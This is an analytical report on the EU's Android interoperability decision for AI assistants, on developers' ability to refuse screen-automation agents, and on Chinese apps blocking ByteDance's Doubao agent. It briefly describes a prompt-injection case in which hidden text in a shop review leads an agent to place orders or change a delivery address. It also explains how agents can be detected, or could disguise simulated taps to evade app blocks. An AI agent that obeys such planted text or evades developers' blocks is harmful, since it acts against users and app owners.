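Paragraph 125 sets three kinds of conditions. The product must be an AI assistant with "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and carry out what a user wants. It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant withstands them.

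The Commission requires the criteria to be objective and precise, but these phrases are neither. *Keeping the Gate* says they contain no metrics the Commission could check, unlike a list of permissions or an API specification. Google could make them more exact, for example by requiring each assistant to reach a certain score against a fixed set of prompt injection attacks. But Google would then be choosing the attacks and the pass mark for its competitors, and a test that Gemini happens to pass easily could still be objective and precise. The consultation on the draft terms in February 2027 is probably rivals' best chance to object.

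The condition about the developer comes close to the kind of trust assessment that the Commission ruled out in its Apple decision. Such an assessment seems hard to avoid entirely, because an agent provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, and someone has to judge whether the provider will notice when an update makes its agent easier to hijack.

To suspend an assistant under paragraph 131, Google needs "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users. *Keeping the Gate* finds this standard unclear, because it could mean conclusive evidence or only evidence that fits Google's own account. It also points to false alarms by Play Protect, Google's system for detecting harmful apps. An assistant that stops working for two weeks because of a false alarm loses users who may not come back, and Gemini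 is already on their phones.

### How much control Google keeps

Google says the scheme is far too loose. Kleidermacher and Liderman say outside certifiers could admit apps to the restricted features "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". *Keeping the Gate* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion based on paragraph 134, under which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certification and appoints the appeal body.

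Those powers are hard to reconcile with Google's phrase "without any oversight". In its post, Google also demands authority to approve, suspend and revoke agents, but the measures already let it suspend and revoke them. It seems to lack a veto over each application before an approved certifier's decision takes effect. The lack of a veto matters for security, because a malicious agent can do damage before anyone revokes its certificate. But a veto is also the power a company would most want if it hoped to slow down a competitor, and giving Google the final decision on every application would make the outside certifiers almost pointless.

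Twelve outside experts signed Google's post to support its call to consult cybersecurity professionals. Several work for testing and certification companies, such as DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS, which know the subject well and are also the sort of company that might apply to become a certifier.

Google's other main objection is that the measures oblige it to give users a way to bypass certification, so that any app could obtain screen automation. Neither the Commission's published answers nor *Keeping the Gate* mentions a bypass. But Google's engineers spent months in technical meetings on these measures, and the claim is specific, so it is probably right. Users could then override certification to run a homemade agent, but a scammer on the phone could also talk a victim through the same steps. How often each happens will depend on the design of the bypass, and the Commission generally leaves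 technical implementation to Google.

A bypass would also ease the concern that Google can shut out competitors through certification, because users could still let in an uncertified assistant. But a company that has to tell its customers to click past a security warning will lose many of them, so a certificate would still be very valuable.

Google also objects that apps need no certification to access ambient data. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that unvetted apps would get "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens. The Commission says that rivals get this access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so "hidden" looks like an exaggeration. Still, it is odd that an app needs no certificate to watch everything on the screen, which could include a user's private messages, when an app that only wants to turn off Bluetooth may need one.

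### What changed between April and July

| | Draft of 27 April 2026 | Decision of 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 13 | 11 |
| Certification | None | Google may require it for five features |
| Deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027, or 1 August 2028 for several wake words at once |
| Reports by Google | A public version of every report when it is due | A public version of the final report on each feature; of other reports only if the Commission asks |
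| Technical means | Specific APIs for many functions | Mostly results, with a general duty to provide and document relevant APIs |

The Commission's list went from 13 features in the draft to 11, but one of the two missing items was moved rather than removed. Access to Gmail, Maps and Google's other apps was a separate item in the draft, and the Commission now lists it under structured integration. *Keeping the Gate* counts the other item, proactive suggestions, as dropped. It would have let any app contribute to the suggestions that Android displays. Rivals can still offer their own proactive suggestions through context-aware intelligence, but that is now a restricted feature.

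For wake words, for example, the draft required Google to create an API, or open an existing one, through which developers could register their sound models. The final text requires only that developers have "the ability to enrol a sound model" and to store and retrieve it. The draft would also have given third parties the same privileged APIs as AICore, or equivalent ones. AICore is the Android component that manages Google's on-device models. The final measures instead give third parties the same functionalities as AICore's models, except those available only to internal components of the operating system.

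*Keeping the Gate* argues that letting Google reach the required result by any means will make the decision harder to enforce. An outside engineer can call a fixed API and compare it with its documentation. If Google chooses the means, the Commission has to test how the phone behaves and show that a rival gets less than Gemini does. The weaker reporting duty also makes enforcement harder, since the draft would have let outsiders follow Google's progress through monthly public reports. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "fire alarm" oversight, in which affected outsiders notice problems and complain, from "police patrols", in which the regulator looks for problems itself. According to the paper, the Commission is moving towards patrols without having the staff for them.

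The criticism of the reporting rules seems right. A monthly public report would take Google little effort, and rivals planning a product for August 2027 would like to know in March whether the work is on schedule. The change to the API duties is more defensible. An API could match its documentation and still be too slow to use, and a duty to deliver results covers that case. Android's internals also change every year, so an order that named particular APIs might soon be out of date. Rivals will be able to test the features before release and should notice if something doesn't work, but they may find it much harder to tell whether it works better for Gemini.

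### Does Article 6(7) cover AI services?

Some critics think the Commission should not have regulated AI assistants under this article at all. ITIF argued that the measures promote competition among AI services "in a way untethered to Android". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) also disputed the Commission's reading of the article in its comments on the draft. Apple argues that the duty covers only features a gatekeeper already uses for its own separate services, and only for the same kinds of use. That interpretation would narrow the measures considerably. Scott Morton, by contrast, thinks the draft correctly identified the points of access that determine whether an assistant can function properly on an Android phone, and was right to make Google share them on the same terms its own services get.

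The critics have a fair starting point, since the Commission can designate virtual assistants but has not designated Gemini. The Commission is arguably regulating the market for assistants through the operating system because it hasn't made the case for regulating that market directly.

But the wording of Article 6(7) mostly favours the Commission. The article protects "providers of services" without limiting the kind of service, and compares their access with that of the gatekeeper's own services. It requires the operating system to be designated, as Android is, but not the gatekeeper's service. If Google gives Gemini a function of Android, the article applies just as it would if Google had given that function to a fitness app.

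Gemini also runs on the iPhone as an ordinary app, which suggests that it is a separate service to which Android gives extra abilities, rather than just a part of Android. This weakens Apple's point about separate services. Apple's other limit, on kinds of use, conflicts with the draft's purpose, which the European Commission described as letting AI services offer "their own innovative use cases".

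The on-device models are the hardest case for the Commission. While a wake-word chip or a permission to open other apps looks like a feature of an operating system, Gemini Nano looks more like a product that Google developed and chose to ship with one. The Commission treats these models as part of the designated operating system, which may accurately describe how Android works today but could also encourage Google to ship its next model separately.

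ITIF also objected that the general duties amount to "de facto public utility regulation". The duties do resemble the rules for an electricity network in some ways, but the article itself requires access to be free and effective, so ITIF is largely objecting to what the legislators decided.

The Commission's reasoning on these points should appear in the full decision. MLex's *EU gives Google DMA specifications on search, interoperability* (2026) came with a provisional public version on 16 July, but *Keeping the Gate*, written six days later, drew on a 32-page list of measures and noted that the full reasoning was still to come. The Commission has promised to publish both.

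### Google goes to court

Alphabet and Google Ireland brought case T-639/26 before the General Court on 28 September 2026, asking it to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Google announced this the next day, together with its appeal against the search data decision, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's argument that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users. The more dramatic language in the coverage mostly concerns search. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) names the data-sharing order in its headline, and the privacy risk Sood describes is that rivals might see people's search queries.

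Challenging a decision before the General Court doesn't suspend it. To get a suspension, Google would have to ask for an interim order and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. In early December, Digital Policy Alert still listed the decision as under appeal and recorded no step after the September filing.

The court is unlikely to rule before the measures take effect. Apple challenged the iPhone decisions in 2025, and its cases were still pending in July 2026. If Google's case takes as long, rival assistants could be operating apps on Android phones before the court decides whether the Commission was entitled to order that access. A judgment for Google would then mean taking away functions that people had started to use. Google has to keep preparing in the meantime, and its draft certification terms are due on 1 February 2027.

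## What app developers can refuse on Android

The Android decision settles what Google must share with rival agents, but it covers much less about the developers whose apps those agents will use. How much a developer can refuse depends on how an agent reaches its app. A developer can refuse access through AppFunctions by doing nothing, but Google documents no setting that lets developers turn off screen automation for their apps.

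### Routes the developer has to open

The programmer utzcoz (2026) traced how AppFunctions works in Android's source code. When a user installs an app, Android adds the app's functions to an index that agents can search. An agent that finds a suitable function sends its request to Android. Android then checks that the agent is on a list of approved agents, that it has access to this app, and that the function is switched on. The app receives the request only if all three checks pass.

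This gives the developer fairly precise control. A pet shop could offer a function for repeating an earlier order but none for changing the delivery address. It could also switch the reorder function off for a week without removing it from the app.

AppSearch probably also leaves the choice to the developer, since the final EU measures don't open up data that an app keeps private. A developer could use AppSearch to let customers search its app and still share nothing with assistants.

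Google also runs Connected Apps, which links outside services to Gemini and Google Search. Until recently Google expanded it through partnerships. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* that Google had opened a preview developers can sign up for.

### How Computer Control operates an app

Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, describes Android's framework for screen automation as a tool for assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled. A task runs as follows:

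1. The assistant must hold a privileged permission. An ordinary app can't get this by asking the user, because Android grants it only to apps whose signatures it recognises.
2. The assistant requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will operate one after another. Only one session can run at a time, and the phone has to be unlocked when it starts.
3. Android asks the user for permission. On the Pixel 10, 9to5Google found that the default was to ask every time.
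4. Android opens the target app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to do, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the task is done.
5. The assistant hands the app over when a step needs a person, or when the user asks to take over.

The target app's developer plays no part in these steps. In its guide, Google's only advice to developers is to follow the usual good practices in app design.

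Android does limit which apps the agent can open. *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a source code change by Ramin, added a strict setting under which only the apps named at the start of a session can open during it. If the pet shop's checkout sends customers to a separate banking app that the assistant didn't name, the agent can't open it. The setting doesn't protect the banking app if the assistant names it at the start.

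According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, Google processes what happens on the virtual screen in the cloud. So a customer who delegates an order may also be sending Google screenshots of the shop's app, including anything it shows about them.

### Which apps Gemini works with

Gemini uses Computer Control only on apps that Google has put on its list. The first six were Uber, DoorDash, Lyft, Grubhub, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July Google announced an expansion to more than 40 apps. In November the main list had 114, and Siddiqui found 20 others in a test version of Android that were not yet on it. The phone also compares each app's signing certificate with the list, so an impostor can't get in by copying a listed app's name.

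Google hasn't explained much about how it chooses the apps. In February McCullough called the first group a "curated selection" from food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing, and wrote that Google was working with a small set of developers. He didn't give the criteria or say whether every developer on the list had agreed to be included.

The Indian apps on the list include Blinkit and the food delivery app Zomato, but not Zomato's rival Swiggy. Blinkit and Zomato belong to the same company, which would fit an arrangement between that company and Google. The pairing could also be a coincidence, or Google may have tested those two apps first.

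Google's choices affect a growing number of people. *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced on 10 November that Google was extending its set of AI features to phones such as the Motorola Signature 27. HelenTech's *Google、Gemini Intelligence のタスク自動化を日本にも展開へ* reported that task automation, which began in the United States and South Korea, would expand to Japan, the UK and India.

Google's list also doesn't restrict other companies' agents. Under the Computer Control guide, each provider decides whether to limit the apps its assistant automates. Once ChatGPT can use the framework in the EU, OpenAI could keep a longer list than Google's, or no list at all. A shop whose app Gemini doesn't automate may then get its first automated orders from an agent whose provider it has never dealt with.

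### Can a developer opt out of screen automation?

Users and employers have controls over app automation. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promised users a setting that turns Gemini's automation on for individual apps. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* explains that Android 17 blocks automation by default in work profiles, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps. On phones that a company manages fully, administrators can disable automation altogether. An employer can therefore keep agents out of an app it didn't write, while the app's own developer has no equivalent control. Google can evidently build such controls, so the lack of one for developers looks like a choice.

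Signing up for Connected Apps may be the closest developers can get to officially opting out of Gemini's screen automation, because Google doesn't use it on those apps. But they would then be giving Gemini access through Connected Apps instead. Rival agents don't have to follow the same rule.

A developer can also mark a screen as sensitive with the FLAG_SECURE setting. According to Google's *Secure sensitive activities*, Android then blocks screenshots of that screen and won't show it on a non-secure display, such as a TV the user is casting to. Banking apps and password managers use the setting, which takes a few lines of code to add.

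Since an agent using Computer Control works from screenshots, screens that an app protects with FLAG_SECURE should appear blank to it. Google's documentation doesn't confirm this. The code in Ramin's change creates a display with a "trusted" flag and shows no "secure" flag, which suggests that protected screens stay hidden. But the change covers only one part of Android, and Google or a phone manufacturer could have altered the behaviour since. Under the EU decision, Google couldn't let Gemini see protected screens while hiding them from certified rivals.

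FLAG_SECURE also blocks things a shop may want to allow. If the pet shop protects its checkout, customers can no longer take a screenshot of their order or show the page to someone helping them remotely. Protecting the whole app would extend these limits to every screen and shut out every agent, including any the shop wants.

Two other settings might help developers refuse agents. One blocks a screen from opening on a non-secure virtual display unless the developer has allowed it to appear on remote devices, according to a copy of Android's source code hosted by the e Foundation. Computer Control runs apps on a virtual device, so the same rule may apply there, but Google doesn't document it as a defence against agents. Google also offers a marker called REQUIRE_SECURE_ENV, which signals to other apps that an app must run in a secure environment, but it only works if the agent provider decides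 to respect it.

Detecting an agent is even harder. When an agent is operating an app, Android notifies the phone's home-screen app so that it can show a marker, but utzcoz describes no such message to the target app. A developer could instead look for traces of the agent. In the code that utzcoz examined, taps come from a virtual touchscreen with its own product number, and every ordinary swipe consists of eleven movements at intervals of 50 milliseconds, which is more regular than a human swipe. But Google can change these details in any update, and a shop that mistakes a customer for an agent would lock that customer out.

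Requiring a fingerprint or password before accepting an order is probably more practical for most small shops. Gemini may pause at such steps anyway and hand control to the user. The check doesn't stop an agent from reading prices or filling a basket, but it gives the shop some assurance that a person approved the purchase, whichever agent prepared it.

### Admitting Gemini and refusing its rivals

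An app that uses AppFunctions receives the calling agent's package name and signature with every request, so it could technically answer Gemini while refusing ChatGPT. Developers have little need to do this at present, because Android lets only approved agents make such requests. From August 2027 at the latest, certified rivals will be able to call the same functions. A developer who built them with only Gemini in mind may then have to add a check to keep the others out.

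It is less clear whether EU law permits that check. The European Commission refers to tasks that apps make available "to AI services", but doesn't explain whether an app may choose among them. An independent developer probably may choose, because Article 6(7) puts no duty on it.

The situation would be different if Google paid the developer to refuse ChatGPT, or made refusal a condition of joining Connected Apps, because Article 13 of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper to undermine its duties by contractual, commercial or technical means. The Commission would need to find out why the developer refused, since a developer that turns Google's rivals away on its own initiative would look much the same from outside as one that does so to please Google.

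With screen automation, a developer has no documented way to tell agents apart. FLAG_SECURE would affect all of them alike, and taps simulated by Gemini and ChatGPT would come through the same Android framework. Google's control of Gemini's list gives it an advantage, because it could agree to remove a developer's app from that list, but the developer would have to make the same request to every other agent provider.

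### ACT's objections and the final measures

ACT (2026), an association for small app companies, gave the fullest account of developers' worries in its response to the Commission's April 2026 draft. It argued that the Commission had framed the case as a contest between one large gatekeeper and large AI challengers, and had published no assessment of the effects on small developers. ACT may not be fully independent, since it told Bloomberg in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding. But its objections are specific enough to check against what the Commission adopted in July.

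ACT's most alarming example concerned AppSearch. In a blog post, ACT warned that any third-party app, "from a banking app to a social media platform", could read what a health tracker had stored on the phone. ACT acknowledged that it was reading the document strictly and had had only two weeks with it. The final measures largely address this concern, because the health tracker must opt in, the user must agree, and Google may require the assistant to have a certificate.

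The objection is much stronger for data on the screen. ACT pointed out that an AI service without any contract with the developer could watch everything a customer enters into the developer's app. The final measures keep this access and don't require a certificate for it. Developers can probably hide their most sensitive screens with FLAG_SECURE, but the decision gives them no control over access to the rest.

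ACT also asked who is responsible under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That law puts most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Two companies that decide this together are joint controllers, and each may have to answer to the people whose data is processed. ACT feared that small developers would have to account for processing that they did not start and could not prevent.

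For screen automation, this fear seems exaggerated. A pet shop that can't stop an agent from reading its screen can hardly have decided why and how the agent does so. The shop may be more likely to share responsibility if it cooperates. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, because it had chosen to embed the button. A shop that builds functions for agents makes a somewhat similar choice. In its answers on the Android decision, the Commission says that the GDPR continues to apply, but not how it divides responsibility here.

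Another complaint was that assistants would compete for a phone's battery and processing power, and that nothing in the draft allowed Android to protect users from overheating or slow phones. The final measures require equal conditions for Google and its rivals, and the rules on background execution must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory. Google should therefore be able to set limits as long as they also apply to Gemini. If this holds in practice, small developers have little to fear on this point.

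ACT objected that the draft set no security standards for screen automation, and the certification scheme followed, possibly as a result. ACT also asked about liability, including for private messages the user didn't intend and forms with wrong data. No similar measure followed, and the Commission's published answers don't mention liability.

The Commission replies to developers in general terms, saying that apps such as email, ride-hailing and messaging services will benefit from "more engagement and discoverability" when more AI services can use them. This is plausible for an app like Zepto, which Gemini can't operate and which might welcome orders through a rival agent. It is less convincing for a shop that earns money from advertising or relies on customers browsing. The Commission gives no figures for either group and doesn't explain why a developer that expects to lose from agents'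 visits shouldn't be able to refuse them.

### A wrong order in a small shop's app

Suppose a customer in Lyon has a card saved in a small pet shop's app and asks an agent to reorder two bags of dog food. The agent uses screen automation, misreads the quantity field and orders twelve. The customer notices the mistake when the delivery arrives three days later.

Google says Gemini can make this kind of error, press the wrong button or complete a purchase without permission. Gemini normally stops before the final step. If the customer then approved the order without reading it, the shop has a good argument that this was an ordinary customer mistake.

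If the agent placed the order by itself, it isn't clear that the customer agreed to buy twelve bags. The shop could argue that the order came from the customer's account, through software the customer had authorised, and that the shop couldn't have known anything was wrong. Courts have long dealt with human representatives who exceed their instructions, but it is unsettled how far the same rules apply to AI agents.

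In this example, EU consumer law may make the argument unnecessary. A consumer who buys online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop must then refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the customer normally pays to return the goods. So the shop can end up paying for part of the agent's mistake without being shown to be at fault. The right to cancel doesn't cover perishable food or goods made to order, and it doesn't help when an agent sends a private message to the wrong person.

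If the customer or the shop wants someone else to bear the loss, each possible target presents a difficulty:

| Who could be asked to pay | Argument for | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Chose the agent and gave it permission; Google's terms make users responsible for Gemini's actions | Those terms are between Google and the user, and the customer may cancel the order |
| The shop | Took the money and has to honour consumer rights | Couldn't see or prevent the error |
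| The agent provider | Its software made the mistake | Its terms may exclude liability, and the shop has no contract with it |
| Google, when the agent is a rival's | Runs Computer Control and may have certified the agent | EU law obliged it to give access; certification concerns security more than accuracy |
| An outside certifier | Approved the agent | Has no contract with the shop, and the Commission's answers don't mention its liability |

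The agent provider is the obvious party to bear the loss, since only it can make the agent count more accurately. A customer could argue that a term placing all responsibility on the user is unfair under EU consumer law. The shop would probably have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, and it won't hire a lawyer to do that over ten bags of dog food. Shops could be left with many small losses like this because none is worth pursuing.

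Google warns that prompt injection might lead an agent to place an order or change a delivery address. If somebody planted the hidden text in a product review in the pet shop's app, the agent provider could instead try to blame the shop for not removing it. A few years ago, hardly anyone had reason to ask whether a shop has to check its reviews for text aimed at machines.

Proving what happened will be difficult too. Google has promised to show users which assistants were active and which apps they used, but only for the past 24 hours. The dog food took three days to arrive, so the assistant's order would no longer be covered. utzcoz found that Android keeps a record of AppFunctions use for seven days, which includes the agent, the target app and the time, but not the quantity ordered. Both records are on the customer's phone, where the shop can't see them.

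If the order had come through AppFunctions, the shop would have received the agent's identity and the requested quantity with it, and could have stored both. The shop could also have written the function to reject orders for more than four bags, or to ask the customer to confirm an order six times the usual size.

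## Chinese apps that blocked ByteDance's phone agent

Google gives Android developers no documented way to turn off screen automation in their apps. In December 2025, the developers of several of China's biggest apps still managed to stop an agent made by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, by preventing their apps from working properly on the ZTE phone it came with. ByteDance withdrew the most contested functions within weeks. On its second phone, on sale since September 2026, the agent doesn't operate any app whose developer objects. By mid-October, developers had refused it access to more than 150 apps.

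### A system permission from ZTE

The Doubao phone assistant, named after ByteDance's AI model, came out on 1 December 2025 on ZTE's nubia M153. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was meant for developers and people in the industry. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reported that in ByteDance's demonstration, the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. It could operate ByteDance's own apps, the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the travel app Trip.com and several others.

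Android normally prevents one app from tapping inside another. The INJECT_EVENTS permission lifts that restriction, and manufacturers usually reserve it for their own system components (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). ByteDance got the permission through its deal with ZTE. ZTE signed ByteDance's assistant with its private system key, so the phone treated the assistant as part of the operating system (Ma, 2025, *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?*).

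For tasks that need planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen to the cloud at each step. Like Gemini, the assistant can operate an app without the app developer's cooperation.

ByteDance still needed a phone manufacturer, and Caixin reports that most refused to give it such deep access, partly because they were building their own AI features. ZTE had a small share of the phone market and more to gain. It let ByteDance shape much of what the user sees. Buyers signed in to the phone with a Doubao account instead of a manufacturer's account, according to the newspaper report *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, found no rule that stopped other manufacturers from making the same deal.

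### Logouts, warnings and withdrawn functions

Apps began blocking the assistant within three days. When users had it operate WeChat, Tencent's app for messaging, payments and other services, WeChat showed an error message about an abnormal login environment and logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed customers a message telling them to disable the assistant before continuing.

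ByteDance defended the assistant in a statement on 3 December but also disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. By 6 December the blocks had spread to Alibaba's apps. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticket app Damai refused logins from the phone even when users opened them by hand. The payment app Alipay also blocked the phone. The assistant could no longer start Tencent's game Honor of Kings, which could reportedly detect attempts at AI control.

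ByteDance then limited the assistant in financial apps and games, and stopped it from collecting the rewards that some apps pay to active users. It cited security and fairness. The limits make some sense, because an agent that plays a game or collects rewards all night puts people who do it by hand at a disadvantage. The limits also removed the uses that app companies could most easily condemn.

### What each side said

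ByteDance's main defence was that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS, which it acknowledged was a system-level permission, only with the user's explicit agreement. It also said that the assistant would not make payments or confirm the user's identity, and that the company would not store screen content in the cloud or train its models on it.

A widely shared video made users doubt the last part of ByteDance's statement. According to Sacks, one user's bank balance, visible on the Doubao phone, also appeared on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. The statement could still be accurate if, for example, the assistant had put the balance into a chat that was then synchronised, though few customers would find this reassuring.

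Tencent denied targeting the assistant. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that the phone may have set off its existing security controls. This is plausible for the first few days, because a login from an unfamiliar phone on which software simulates touches looks a lot like an attempt to take over an account. But those controls can't explain why, in October 2026, WeChat was on the list of apps that had explicitly refused the assistant.

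Tencent also has written rules to rely on, at least for its games. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, cites Tencent Games' ban on using unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins or systems with its games and related services. The ban is broad enough to cover AI agents as well as cheating tools, and it makes no exception for software the user has chosen.

The banks' problem was that they couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. When a bank sees a strange series of taps, it has to decide whether they came from the customer's agent or a thief.

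Commercial motives also mattered. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies regard user data as their lifeline. According to Caixin, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and blocked links from two rival office apps in 2020, citing privacy both times. This record is consistent with both a serious concern for privacy and the use of privacy as an argument against competitors.

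### Why consent from the user and the manufacturer was not enough

ZTE could give ByteDance control of the phone but not of anyone's WeChat account, because those accounts are on Tencent's servers and Tencent decides whether to accept a login.

An app can look for signs of the phone model or the assistant and refuse the whole session, which is much easier than recognising every simulated tap. Taobao seems to have done something like this, since it turned away people who were tapping the screen themselves. The method is crude and hurts customers who bought the phone but never use the agent, but it is cheap for the app company and works immediately.

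Logging users out also puts the pressure on them instead of on ByteDance. People in China message, pay and book through WeChat, so a buyer forced to choose between the assistant and a WeChat account would almost certainly keep the account. Even occasional logouts are enough to make people stop experimenting with the assistant.

ByteDance could have tried to disguise the phone or make the taps look more human, but doing so would have put its customers' accounts at risk and undermined its claim that the assistant did nothing resembling hacking. Outsiders can't check why an account was flagged, because companies keep their security rules secret. Tencent's denial is therefore hard to disprove, and a user who loses access may never learn whether the agent was the cause.

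### The second phone lets developers refuse

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and the nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with it two days later. The new version can search the phone's photos, messages and notes, but TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that its control of other apps is only a beta feature. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers limit what the agent does in their apps.

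A developer can refuse the agent completely or bar only certain actions. *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (罗, 2026) lists screenshots, simulated input and changes to content as actions that developers can restrict separately. Developers can also set limits for single pages, so a restaurant could let the agent read its menu but block it from the checkout. Doubao promises to respond to a refusal within three working days, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*.

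For the first 30 days, the agent stayed out of third-party apps by default. After 14 October, ByteDance began giving the agent access to apps that hadn't refused, in stages according to risk (杨, 2026, *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*). A developer that does nothing therefore ends up admitting the agent. This suits ByteDance, because small developers may never hear of SAEP. SAEP still gives them more control than Google's screen automation does, because it lets them refuse.

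The list of refusals grew on the day ByteDance published it. The morning report by 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 apps, and by late evening 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) had 155:

| Company or group | Apps refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings, the AI assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap, the AI assistant Qwen |
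| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | The short-video app Kuaishou |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | The food delivery app Meituan |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Smart home apps |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, several banks, the three big telecom operators |

The true number is probably higher, because the entries for Tencent and Alibaba are marked as non-exhaustive. ByteDance doesn't publish the developers' reasons, though a bank's are easy to guess. The reasons are less obvious for DeepSeek and Kimi, which are AI products that handle neither bank transfers nor food orders. 吕 attributes their refusal to competition, since an outside assistant could operate their apps through the screen to complete its own tasks. They may also not want to pay for the computing power that a rival's agent uses.

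Users can still open all these apps by hand. But SAEP governs only what ByteDance's agent does, and doesn't require developers to let their apps run on the phone. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings showed warnings about their device and logged them out. Doubao said the next day that its assistant had performed no operations on Tencent's game systems, and that Tencent hadn't given it a clear answer. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If Doubao is right, an agent provider's customers can be locked out of an app even when the agent respects the developer's refusal.

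### The agents that big apps prefer

Tencent and Alibaba do not oppose agents in general. Sacks describes Alipay's Zhixiabao service as a portal through which AI agents can reach functions such as food delivery. *AI手机入口之争* (购机指南局, 2026), a phone-buying guide on the news site Sina, reports that WeChat opened its own agent in August 2026 and that Meituan, JD.com and the ride-hailing company Didi quickly announced they would join.

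If the guide is right, Meituan blocks ByteDance's agent in 11 apps but has joined Tencent's. Ma had predicted a difference of this kind. In Ma's scenario, a Tencent assistant would send requests to mini-programs, the small apps that other companies run inside WeChat. Each company would decide what its mini-program offers and would get the customer's order, without having to let anyone read its main app's screen. Ma also warns that companies depend on WeChat for logins, payments and new customers, so they would find it hard to turn Tencent down.

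ByteDance has been looking for similar arrangements. In June 钛媒体's *智能体第一案，判了什么* relayed a report that ByteDance might have reached a deal with Alibaba to use APIs for taxis, food delivery and tickets. The 23 Alibaba refusals in October don't rule this out, because SAEP covers only screen automation. But a deal that gave Doubao the most popular functions would presumably have been announced by the time the new phone went on sale, when buyers were complaining that many everyday apps didn't work with it.

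### Does the app have to consent?

Chinese lawyers call the disputed requirement dual authorisation, meaning that an agent needs the app's consent as well as the user's. On the day the M153 came out, an industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines that tend to support this requirement. Under the guidelines, which aren't law, an agent must not bypass an app's verification by simulating the user's behaviour. The committee also acknowledges in them that a solid system of dual consent will take time to build.

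The idea comes from older disputes about data. 虎嗅's *亚马逊赢得法院禁令* (2026) describes a Chinese rule of triple authorisation, under which data could move from one platform to another company only with the consent of the user, then the platform, then the user again. More recently, courts have left some room for people to move their own data as long as this doesn't harm the platform.

冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues that dual authorisation shouldn't become a general rule for agents. Judges developed it case by case, under a general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, to deal with harm that had already occurred between competitors, not to require advance permission for everyday errands. China's data protection law requires the consent of the person the data is about, and 冀 finds no basis in it for a veto by the company that stores the data. Under dual authorisation, a traveller could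 legally press the search button in a flight app, but an agent told to press it would first need the app's permission.

冀 also relies on Article 13(3), a provision added to the competition law in 2025. It forbids a business from using improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or evading or breaking technical management measures, to obtain or use data lawfully held by another business. 冀 takes this to mean that legality now depends on how an agent behaves rather than on whether the platform agreed beforehand.

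That reading works well as long as the app does not block agents. Once an app detects and blocks them, an agent that gets past the block to read the screen may well be evading a technical measure, even if the user wanted it to. An app company could then veto agents' access by blocking them, even if a clause in its terms of service would not have been enough.

A court order from 30 April 2026 points in this direction. According to 钛媒体, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the makers of an open-source agent to stop offering it for download, stop evading the plaintiff's technical measures, and delete their tutorials and data. The agent used Android's accessibility functions, which exist to help disabled people operate a phone, to tap and type in other apps. The defendants argued that their software was open source and non-profit, but the court issued the order anyway. 钛媒体 calls it China's first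 interim order of this kind against an agent, and concludes that dual authorisation is becoming the standard. But an interim order doesn't decide the case, and this one concerned evading a block. It is little guide to how a court would treat an agent that stays out of apps that refuse it access, as Doubao now does.

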